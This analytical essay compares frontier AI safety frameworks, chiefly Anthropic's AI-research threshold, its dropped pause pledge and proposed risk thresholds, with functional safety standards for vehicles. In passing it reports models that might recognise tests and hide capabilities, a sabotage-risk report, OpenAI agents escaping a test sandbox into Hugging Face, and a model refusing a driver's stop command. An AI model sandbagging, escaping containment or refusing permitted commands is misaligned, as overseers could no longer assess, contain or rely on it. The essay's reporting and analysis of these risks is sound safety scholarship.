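Anthropic's threshold for AI research has caused the most trouble. One way to cross it is for models to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", which requires three things:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research.
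- Automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power together normally improve AI by a factor of 9 a year. At double the rate, AI would improve by a factor of 81 in a year, because the second year's gains multiply the first year's. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since they might still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

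METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The best estimate is just below the threshold, but the interval includes values well above it. The increase could also be larger when measured against research done without AI tools, since these tools may already have been helping in the earlier period.

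In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, on her reading of the evidence and the policy, the company had already crossed it.

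Anthropic warned in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated 9 November and concluded that this model had probably not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the declaration and the system card can both be right, because the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the company's expected progress.

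Acting on a forecast makes sense when a danger could grow quickly, because safeguards take time to build. But the finding is then hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on Anthropic's expectations about models that nobody has trained yet rather than on a benchmark they could rerun.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for signs of trouble, try unusual ways to improve security, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and publish the results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already met a related goal in October, for an automated system that finds jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers.

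The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced two further steps on 30 November. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. Neither step followed automatically from the policy.

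### When tests miss what a model can do

The reliability of a finding that a model is below a threshold depends on how well testers drew out the model's abilities. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

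Best-of-N can change a result substantially. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 1 attempt in 20. A test that allows one attempt gives a success rate of 5%, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, and can tell when one works, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

To allow for such surprises, Anthropic's first policy required tests to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in scale away from a threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 after finding that its techniques couldn't predict abilities well enough to support an exact margin.

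A more capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, or hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both possibilities among the limitations of its analysis. More attempts wouldn't solve this problem if the model held back every time.

Sometimes no test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This was sensible because the company could take precautions without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

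### The dropped pledge to pause

The developer can also change the rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed the unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026.

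Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In the second case, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

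That leaves out the case where several companies are close together and one is careless. Competitive pressure would be strongest in that case, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The second commitment no longer applies if even one rival is reckless.

In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of criticisms that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting SB 53. The delayed training run in November is further evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. But the purpose of a pledge is to let outsiders know in advance what the company will do when stopping is expensive, and object if it doesn't do it.

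The argument about rivals also depends on the assumption that they won't follow a company that holds back. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express. Their support doesn't mean they will stop, but it suggests that one company's restraint can influence others.

OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Small adjustments could add up to a large one. If ten successive releases each raised the overall risk by 10%, it would end up 2.6 times as high.

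Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold definition for new biological weapons in May 2026 and for AI research in April and July. Since July, the AI research threshold doesn't apply if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic argues that the constant trend might continue in that case. The change is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic publishes each change with an explanation, so others can debate whether it is justified.

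### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured how much the frameworks commit developers to. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
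|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The governance gap is the easiest to close, since companies can copy existing arrangements from elsewhere. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside their chosen list.

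No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition and described pauses with phrases such as "may consider", so nothing they did could break these commitments.

The scores are for written commitments, and a company might take good precautions it hasn't written down or neglect ones it has. The evaluators were also partly applying their own criteria, because one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management scheme on which the criteria are based. The evaluation predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's 34% doesn't reflect the dropped pledge or the new Risk Reports.

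### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that every company would share and an outsider could check. For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm. Each type of attack has a number of attempts per year (*N*), a probability of success (*P*) and an average harm per success (*h*). The harm that AI adds is the difference between the world with the model and the world without it:

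added harm = (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *h* without AI)

In an invented example, criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. An attack has three stages, which succeed 50%, 20% and 10% of the time if the earlier stages have succeeded, so 1% of attacks work and the annual harm is $100 million. A new model doubles the success rate of the last stage and leads to 50% more attacks. Now 2% of 15,000 attacks work, so the model has raised the annual harm by $200 million, to $300 million.

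The result also depends on how the company releases the model. If releasing it only to vetted customers cut the added harm to a tenth, the figure would be $20 million. Publishing the weights could raise the figure above $200 million, because users could remove the safeguards.

This turns a phrase such as "severe scale" into a number that people can dispute. But most of the inputs are guesses. The researchers chose the success rates, numbers of attacks and effects of release for illustration. Even their starting point, an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A limit of 1% extra harm could therefore mean from $1 billion to $10 billion.

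An annual total also counts 1,000 thefts of $1 million each the same as one attack that costs $1 billion. SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, and the frameworks exist mainly to prevent very large events. A common threshold would therefore probably need a separate limit for such events.

The proposal's results differ by field. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, which makes a shared minimum feasible. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies. In biology, the evidence is too limited to support any number.

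For AI research, the researchers would measure AI progress, establish its normal rate, and check whether a new model breaks the trend, rather than estimate harm. They believe this already fits the wording of all three companies' thresholds. METR's investigation came close to testing the idea, with unusually good access to Anthropic's data. Even so, an auditor could not have determined from its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 whether the company had passed a limit of 2.

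## What each definition counts as harm, as risk and as acceptable

Before people can call a system safe, they have to decide which harms count, what they are judging, where they expect danger to come from, how much risk they will accept and who sets that level. The table lists the answers found in each set of documents.

| Question | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | Frontier frameworks |
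|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment, of any size | Injury to people, of any size | Any "loss", including injury to animals and damage to property or the environment | Mass deaths or very large economic damage, from a short list of dangers |
| What do people judge? | An AI component in a particular product | The AI in a particular vehicle | The whole product in use, with its maps, staff and other support | A model, then the safeguards around it |
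| Where does danger come from? | Faults, wrong outputs and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Faults and functional insufficiencies | Anything that could make the product cause a loss | Deliberate misuse, and models that act on their own or speed up AI research |
| How do they measure risk? | Probability and severity of harm | Probability and severity of harm | Probability and severity, for the whole product | By the model's capability, usually without a probability |
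| What is acceptable? | A risk that is tolerable in its context | No unreasonable risk | The level that the safety case defines and justifies | A capability below the threshold, or safeguards the company judges sufficient; at Anthropic, benefits that justify the risk |
| Who decides? | TR 5469 doesn't specify | The carmaker, project by project | The developer, while an assessor checks the argument | The company's leaders |

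### The size of the harm and the source of the danger

The engineering documents set no minimum size for harm, so a single broken wrist counts. Frontier frameworks start at much larger events, but companies differ on how large. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's definition for misuse covers attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, that kill over 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta instead lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. A $20 billion wave of fraud could therefore count under Meta's framework but would be too small to meet OpenAI's definition.

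Many small harms can add up to a large one without crossing any of these thresholds. If a chatbot's wrong advice on medicine doses killed 200 patients over a year, one at a time, the company could still truthfully report that its model was below every threshold for biology, cyberattacks and AI research.

The two families also differ on whether a better AI system is safer. Under functional safety standards, a pedestrian detector that misses fewer people makes a car safer, but under frontier AI frameworks, a model that gives better answers about viruses may become more dangerous, because some of the people asking may want to hurt others. An engineer would find no fault in that model, since it does exactly what its users ask.

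TR 5469 tells engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. In a factory, this is usually something like a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam. The worker wants to finish the job without getting hurt, so a better guard or a clearer warning may be enough. But someone who wants a biological weapon will keep looking for a way around a model's safeguards.

Danger from a model's own aims is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but describes them as exploratory and attaches no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman raise a broader concern, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities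 went far beyond what people can understand. Such a loss of control would not require a broken part, a malicious user or a hostile aim.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, while a risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form of a risk threshold: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

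All figures in this illustration are invented. Every year, 1,000 people each attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. A new model raises this to 0.05%. The company can add safeguards that block 99% of the model's help.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by the model |
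|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.01% | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.05% | 0.5 | 500 | 400 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.0104% | 0.104 | 104 | 4 |

The added deaths are the number of attempts, times the rise in the chance of success, times the deaths per success:

1,000 × 0.0004 × 1,000 = 400

The safeguards don't change the model's capability, but they reduce the added risk by a factor of 100. If the company had a risk threshold of 10 added deaths a year, it could release the model only with the safeguards.

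A capability threshold determines whether this model needs safeguards, but it doesn't limit how many deaths could still occur with them in place. Safeguards that blocked only 90% of the model's help would leave 40 added deaths a year, and the company might call those sufficient too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company that set a measurable target for such safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding. It also found no company that expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity.

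The four expected deaths a year in this example come from one additional attack every 250 years that kills 1,000 people. Regulators in other industries often set separate limits for events that kill many people at once, even where the same average number of deaths may seem tolerable for a technology that hundreds of millions of people use. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of these limits. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an event with 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, and 1 in a million as acceptable. The risk from the model with safeguards is 40 times the level the Commission treated as unacceptable. To reduce the risk to that level, the safeguards would have to stop 99.975% of the help.

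Many regulators also cap the risk to any one person, commonly at a 1 in a million chance of death per year. The model would easily meet this limit, because even 400 added deaths a year, spread evenly over 8 billion people, would give each person a 1 in 20 million chance of death. A regulator who used only this limit would accept the model without any safeguards, even though it would fail the British limit for large events with safeguards in place.

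These comparisons can't settle what limit AI should have, because a general-purpose model may bring far greater benefits than a lorry full of chlorine and can affect people anywhere in the world. Regulators also disagree with one another. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment treats a 1-in-a-billion yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable, which is 100,000 times stricter than the British figure for transport.

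The added harm also depends on the baseline. The illustration's baseline is a world with no such model, in which 100 people a year would die. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if two companies released equally helpful models together, each could use a world with the other's model as its baseline. Both would then report zero added deaths, even though 400 more people a year would die than if neither model existed.

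### Are capabilities easier to measure?

Developers have good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because testers can check whether a model succeeds at a task, while there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

Koessler and colleagues largely accept this defence. Analysts have few incidents to learn from, so they must rely on models and expert judgment, which are less reliable. Researchers also poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers and the weaknesses they might exploit.

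If the number of attempts and the rise in the chance of success in the illustration could each be ten times higher or lower than assumed, the model could add anywhere from 4 to 40,000 deaths a year. A limit of 10 deaths would be almost useless as a strict rule, because an analyst could defend an estimate on either side of it.

But a capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty about the number of attackers. A company that allows models to raise an attacker's chance of success to 0.05% without safeguards accepts about 40 added deaths a year if there are 100 attackers, and about 4,000 if there are 10,000. If it never estimates the number of attackers, it accepts added deaths without knowing how many.

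The number can also change after the company has set its threshold. The number of attackers could increase tenfold without changing the result of any test of the model. Ten of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside their models, such as attackers' growing abilities.

Testers can't measure the most important capability directly, either. An experiment to detect a rise in success from 0.01% to 0.05% would need tens of thousands of people in each group, all trying to carry out the attack. Testers instead measure something safer and more common, such as how well beginners complete one step of a laboratory procedure with the model's help. They then have to estimate what the result means for a real attack, which requires some of the same uncertain judgments as a risk estimate.

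Altman and Brockman want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and OpenAI proposes to define these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

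Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose a risk threshold. Analysts would then build a risk model, which describes the steps from a capability to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold. The company would base its decisions mostly on the resulting capability threshold, but would also consider expert judgment and other evidence.

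In the illustration, a limit of 40 added deaths a year would allow the chance of success to rise from 0.01% to 0.014%. The company would need safeguards for any model that raised it further. If an intelligence agency later found that there were 10,000 attackers rather than 1,000, the highest allowable chance would fall to 0.0104%. These figures would still be very uncertain, but critics could see which assumption they disagreed with and how much it mattered.

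Companies would have an incentive to keep their estimates low. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent, producing more of it and releasing it. No single expert would then control the final figure. Regulators could also check the company's estimates or produce their own.

Risk estimates would also help a company decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, which it can't determine from a capability level alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Under the ALARP principle, OpenAI would have to keep the monitoring unless this overhead were grossly disproportionate to the harm the monitoring prevents.

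Because risk is hard to estimate, it makes sense to use capability tests for everyday decisions and to avoid treating any single risk figure as decisive. But companies should still state how much risk they consider acceptable, because even a rough limit, with its assumptions written down, would let people notice when a company relaxed it.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the policy research organisation AI Now Institute, make a harsher criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI laboratories of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing the terms of safety engineering while replacing its methods and thresholds with weaker ones.

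Khlaaf and Myers West start from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as TR 5469 does. Under that definition, someone has to decide which risks are tolerable before anyone can show that a system is safe. They argue that laboratories skip this decision. Laboratories claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't specify what would count as one or how low its probability must be.

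Traditionally, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit already derived from the tolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West object to a version of Google DeepMind's framework in which developers set a target for the robustness of their safeguards based on a safety case. This would be like letting the robot arm's engineers choose the limit of 1 failure in 5,000 while writing the argument that the arm met it. They would be tempted to choose a limit the arm could already meet.

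They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term often means trying to make a model produce harmful text. This can expose weak safeguards, but without a particular use in mind, testers can't tell which outputs would lead to injury or how often.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who sets the limits. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society's decision-makers should judge whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equivalent to the risks people accept in ordinary life. An AI company that follows its own framework both assesses the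 risk and accepts it on behalf of everyone else.

The evidence supports this part of the charge well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance and almost none sought outside advice or public input on it. Koessler and colleagues are more sympathetic to the frameworks, but they too consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. Altman and Brockman now argue that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. According to InfoCom, their proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do.

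The claim that laboratories have weakened the thresholds is less convincing for general-purpose models, because no regulator had set a threshold of tolerable risk for them. The machine learning standards also fall short of Starr's ideal, since ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 both let the developer decide what risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West offer safety integrity levels as an example of risk thresholds, but engineers can choose the right level only after someone has decided what risk is tolerable.

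Their criticism applies more clearly when a model enters a field that already has strict limits. Suppose a developer wanted its model to control the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and offered as evidence a finding that the model was below the developer's bioweapons threshold. The plant's engineers would need to know how often the shutdown would fail, which that finding doesn't measure. If they accepted it because both documents used the word "safe", the plant would have a weaker standard than before.

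Khlaaf and Myers West also call concerns about autonomous models speculative, but events have since weakened that point. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded from the incident that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain its most capable models. A traditional hazard analysis would now have to include agents that attack outside systems, because such an attack has happened, although one break-in doesn't establish the probability of a catastrophe.

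### Can a model be safe on its own?

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, questions whether anyone should call a model safe at all. He was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, which defined the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He argues that this definition confuses safety with reliability.

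In the tradition that Dobbe takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, its operators and their procedures, while reliability can be a property of one component. A system can therefore be unsafe even when a component is reliable. For example, a facial recognition program that never makes a mistake could help a government persecute a minority more efficiently. A system can also be safe despite an unreliable component, as in aviation, where weather models sometimes make wrong predictions but pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

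Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers have to work out what safety requires in a particular setting and derive the model's requirements from that. In the traffic-sign example, they started from a permissible number of missed signs. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether customers will use it to write poems or to advise surgeons, and so has no single setting to start from.

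The illustration supports him because the same model added either 400 or 4 deaths, depending on the safeguards around it. Both figures also depended on assumed numbers of attackers and victims, which cannot be found by testing the model.

However, some findings about a model carry over from one product to another. If a model gives attackers no help, it does not raise their chance of success and so adds no deaths, however many attackers there are. A developer can establish this once rather than for every product. The finding covers only the danger the developer tested for, and it may stop being true if a customer gives the model new tools or specialist data. It supports the statement "we found no dangerous capability of this kind", which is much narrower than "this model is safe".

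Developers also have a reason to examine the model apart from its usual safeguards, because thieves who copied its weights could run it without the developer's monitoring and access limits. In the illustration, the added deaths could then rise from 4 back towards 400. A company that had tested only the complete product would not have measured this danger.

OpenAI now looks at more than the model. It describes separate reviews for research, use by its own employees and public release, and judges at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. This is closer to Dobbe's approach, but OpenAI's reviewers can't assess every hospital or bank that will use the model, so the developers of a hospital product still have to show that doctors will notice its mistakes.

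Dobbe also doubts that product standards can ensure AI safety, because he thinks they focus too much on technical measures. He is concerned about harms that neither family covers well, including damage to democratic institutions and the energy use of large models. He also warns against blaming users for malfunctions that developers could have foreseen. For example, a company that knows its chatbot sometimes invents doses of medicine can't leave patients to catch the errors.

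### A wider idea of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever the size of the harm and whether or not the research uses engineering methods. They reject the idea that either family should define the field.

This account weakens the case for returning AI safety to safety engineering, as some critics want. The two philosophers cite research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. Both aim to reduce harm, but neither uses recognisable engineering methods. The philosophers also argue that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. Treating AI safety as only a branch of safety engineering would exclude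 some of the people who study the least familiar dangers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are just as critical of a field that deals only with catastrophes. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training data, so someone who works on one problem may help solve the other. They also worry that focusing only on future catastrophes would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation of their current products.

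Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that catastrophic risks would lose only their automatic priority in a wider field, in reply to the objection that those risks would receive less attention. If preventing a pandemic would reduce harm more than preventing discrimination, it would still come first when projects are judged on their merits.

That reply assumes people can compare the merits. A funder weighing a small chance of a pandemic against thousands of documented cases of discrimination would need some idea of how likely the pandemic is, which developers say nobody can estimate well. The philosophers' claim that a wider field would reduce more harm is also partly true by assumption, because they imagine a research community that already chooses projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. Real funders may misjudge this, so reserving some money for rare catastrophes could be a sensible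 precaution.

A definition of a research field also doesn't have to be a rule for releasing products. Researchers can study every harm from AI while a company uses a special procedure for the few that could kill thousands of people. The wider definition doesn't establish who should decide, either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions about power and legitimacy largely outside AI safety because such questions are not naturally about reducing harm. Khlaaf and Myers West would say this leaves out the most important question.

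The developers defend their narrower focus on practical grounds. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and that it sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies handle other harms under other policies. This division is reasonable if the other policies are equally strong and outsiders can check them. But the companies rarely explain why their frameworks cover some dangers and not others. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. Cohere explained that it excluded autonomous models partly because research on them was immature, but a lack of good evidence could equally be a reason for caution.

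Developers also say that no one can yet fully meet the demands of traditional safety engineering. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and says they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can usually rely on a new wing obeying the same physics as the old one, whereas a new AI model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not and that last year's tests do not cover.

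This explains why the evidence for a frontier model may be weaker than the evidence for an aircraft, but not why the company should withhold the level of risk it accepts. Google DeepMind says its assessments now include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company only 10% for defining its risk tolerance in words, because its framework referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without saying what "heightened" or "severe" meant.

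## Applying the functional safety standards to a frontier model

Applying functional safety standards to one frontier model can help show whether the standards could cover the concerns in frontier AI frameworks. Suppose a carmaker uses the model to plan a car's path and as a voice assistant in the cabin. A supplier uses the same model to write the software for an emergency brake, and the model's developer offers it to the public as a chat service.

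### One model in four roles

A frontier model would probably be in Class III under TR 5469, the class with no adequate set of methods. Its usage level depends on its role.

| Role | Equipment under control | Usage level | Result for a Class III model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner of a car's path | The car | A1, or C if another system already makes the risk tolerable | No known set of methods |
| Cabin assistant | The car | D if it can't affect any safety function, otherwise C | At D, existing standards apply; at C, no known set of methods |
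| Tool that writes safety software | The car | B1 | No known set of methods |
| Public chat service | None | None | TR 5469 doesn't apply |

A separate emergency brake that makes the risk tolerable would move the planner from level A1 to level C, as the laser scanner did for the robot arm's network. TR 5469 also covers ordinary safety functions that protect people from equipment an AI controls. The carmaker's best option is therefore to assure the brake and assume that the planner could issue any command. There would still be no recognised method for assuring the planner itself, but its failures would matter much less.

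A cabin assistant that only plays music and reads messages aloud could be at level D, and TR 5469 gives a sandbox as an example of the separation this level requires. But OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so designers can't assume that a sandbox will contain a highly capable model.

The assistant can also affect safety through the driver, even if its software is separated from the car's controls. If the driver has to supervise the car, a wrong explanation of a warning light could contribute to a crash. TR 5469 explicitly includes non-technical measures in functional safety, so a strict assessor could put this assistant at level C.

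The coding tool is at level B1 because the brake software it writes will act automatically. Engineers could review that software like any other code, and TR 5469 describes a similar route in which a person extracts knowledge from a model and re-implements it as ordinary software. But TR 5469's table rates the tool as well as the result, and the report has no methods for a Class III tool. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't fill this gap, since ISO gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Review is also harder if the tool writes ten times as much code as a human programmer, because the same reviewers then have a tenth of the time for each line.

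The chat service has no usage level because it has no equipment under control, TR 5469's term for the machinery or plant that a safety function keeps in a safe state. Every level describes how an AI relates to a safety system for such equipment. Level D does not apply even though the chat service affects no safety function, because designers reach that level by separating the AI from a safety function that exists.

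A developer could stretch the definition, which includes whole systems and equipment for "other activities", by treating the chat service as the equipment and a classifier that blocks weapons instructions as the safety function. The classifier would then be at level A1 and the model at level C. But this would leave out much of the danger, because shutting down the chat service doesn't take back instructions that a user has already read, whereas cutting the power to a robot arm ends the hazard.

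### Language models that take driving commands

Some developers are already testing roles between the cabin assistant and the planner. For *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover ran one such system, Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. Speech recognition software transcribes the request, and a language model interprets it and selects a short program to operate the vehicle.

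The researchers tested four models. For each, they spoke 30 standard commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and compared the model's choices with those of a simple keyword rule.

| Model | Agreed with the keyword rule | Average response time | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
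| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 17.5 seconds, without speech recognition | 105 seconds |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in the fastest model's average response time and almost 3 kilometres in 105 seconds.

An action can match the rule and still be wrong. When the driver asked the car to speed up, the rule and all four models selected a left lane change. In another case, speech recognition returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a left lane change. When the driver asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request.

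Feakins and colleagues then tried to write a safety argument for a feature of this kind in a defined vehicle and use. They concentrated on one hazardous event, steering that comes too late, and divided the argument into two branches:

- Delay from slow responses. This branch uses ISO 21448 and relies on computing power, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring.
- Delay from value misalignment. This branch uses ISO/PAS 8800 and relies on the choice of model, its evaluation, and guardrails around it.

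They couldn't complete either branch. Most of the models were too slow for safe steering, and it was still unclear how a safety monitor would work.

The researchers claim only that these failures can happen. Thirty commands are enough to show that, but not to show how often they happen. The refusal to stop came from the oldest of the four models, and developers have released more capable ones since.

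ISO/PAS 8800 expects developers to trace their data to safety requirements, but a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model doesn't control the model's data or training, however good the model is. ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes the development of AI that isn't part of the vehicle. If the model ran in a data centre, the document would cover its effects on the car but not how its developer built it.

### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

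The term "value alignment" in ISO/PAS 8800 could cover a refusal to stop. Feakins and colleagues quote its definition as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system", but they found only a few short sections on the subject. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft shows about a page on "alignment of intention", in an annex that contains no requirements.

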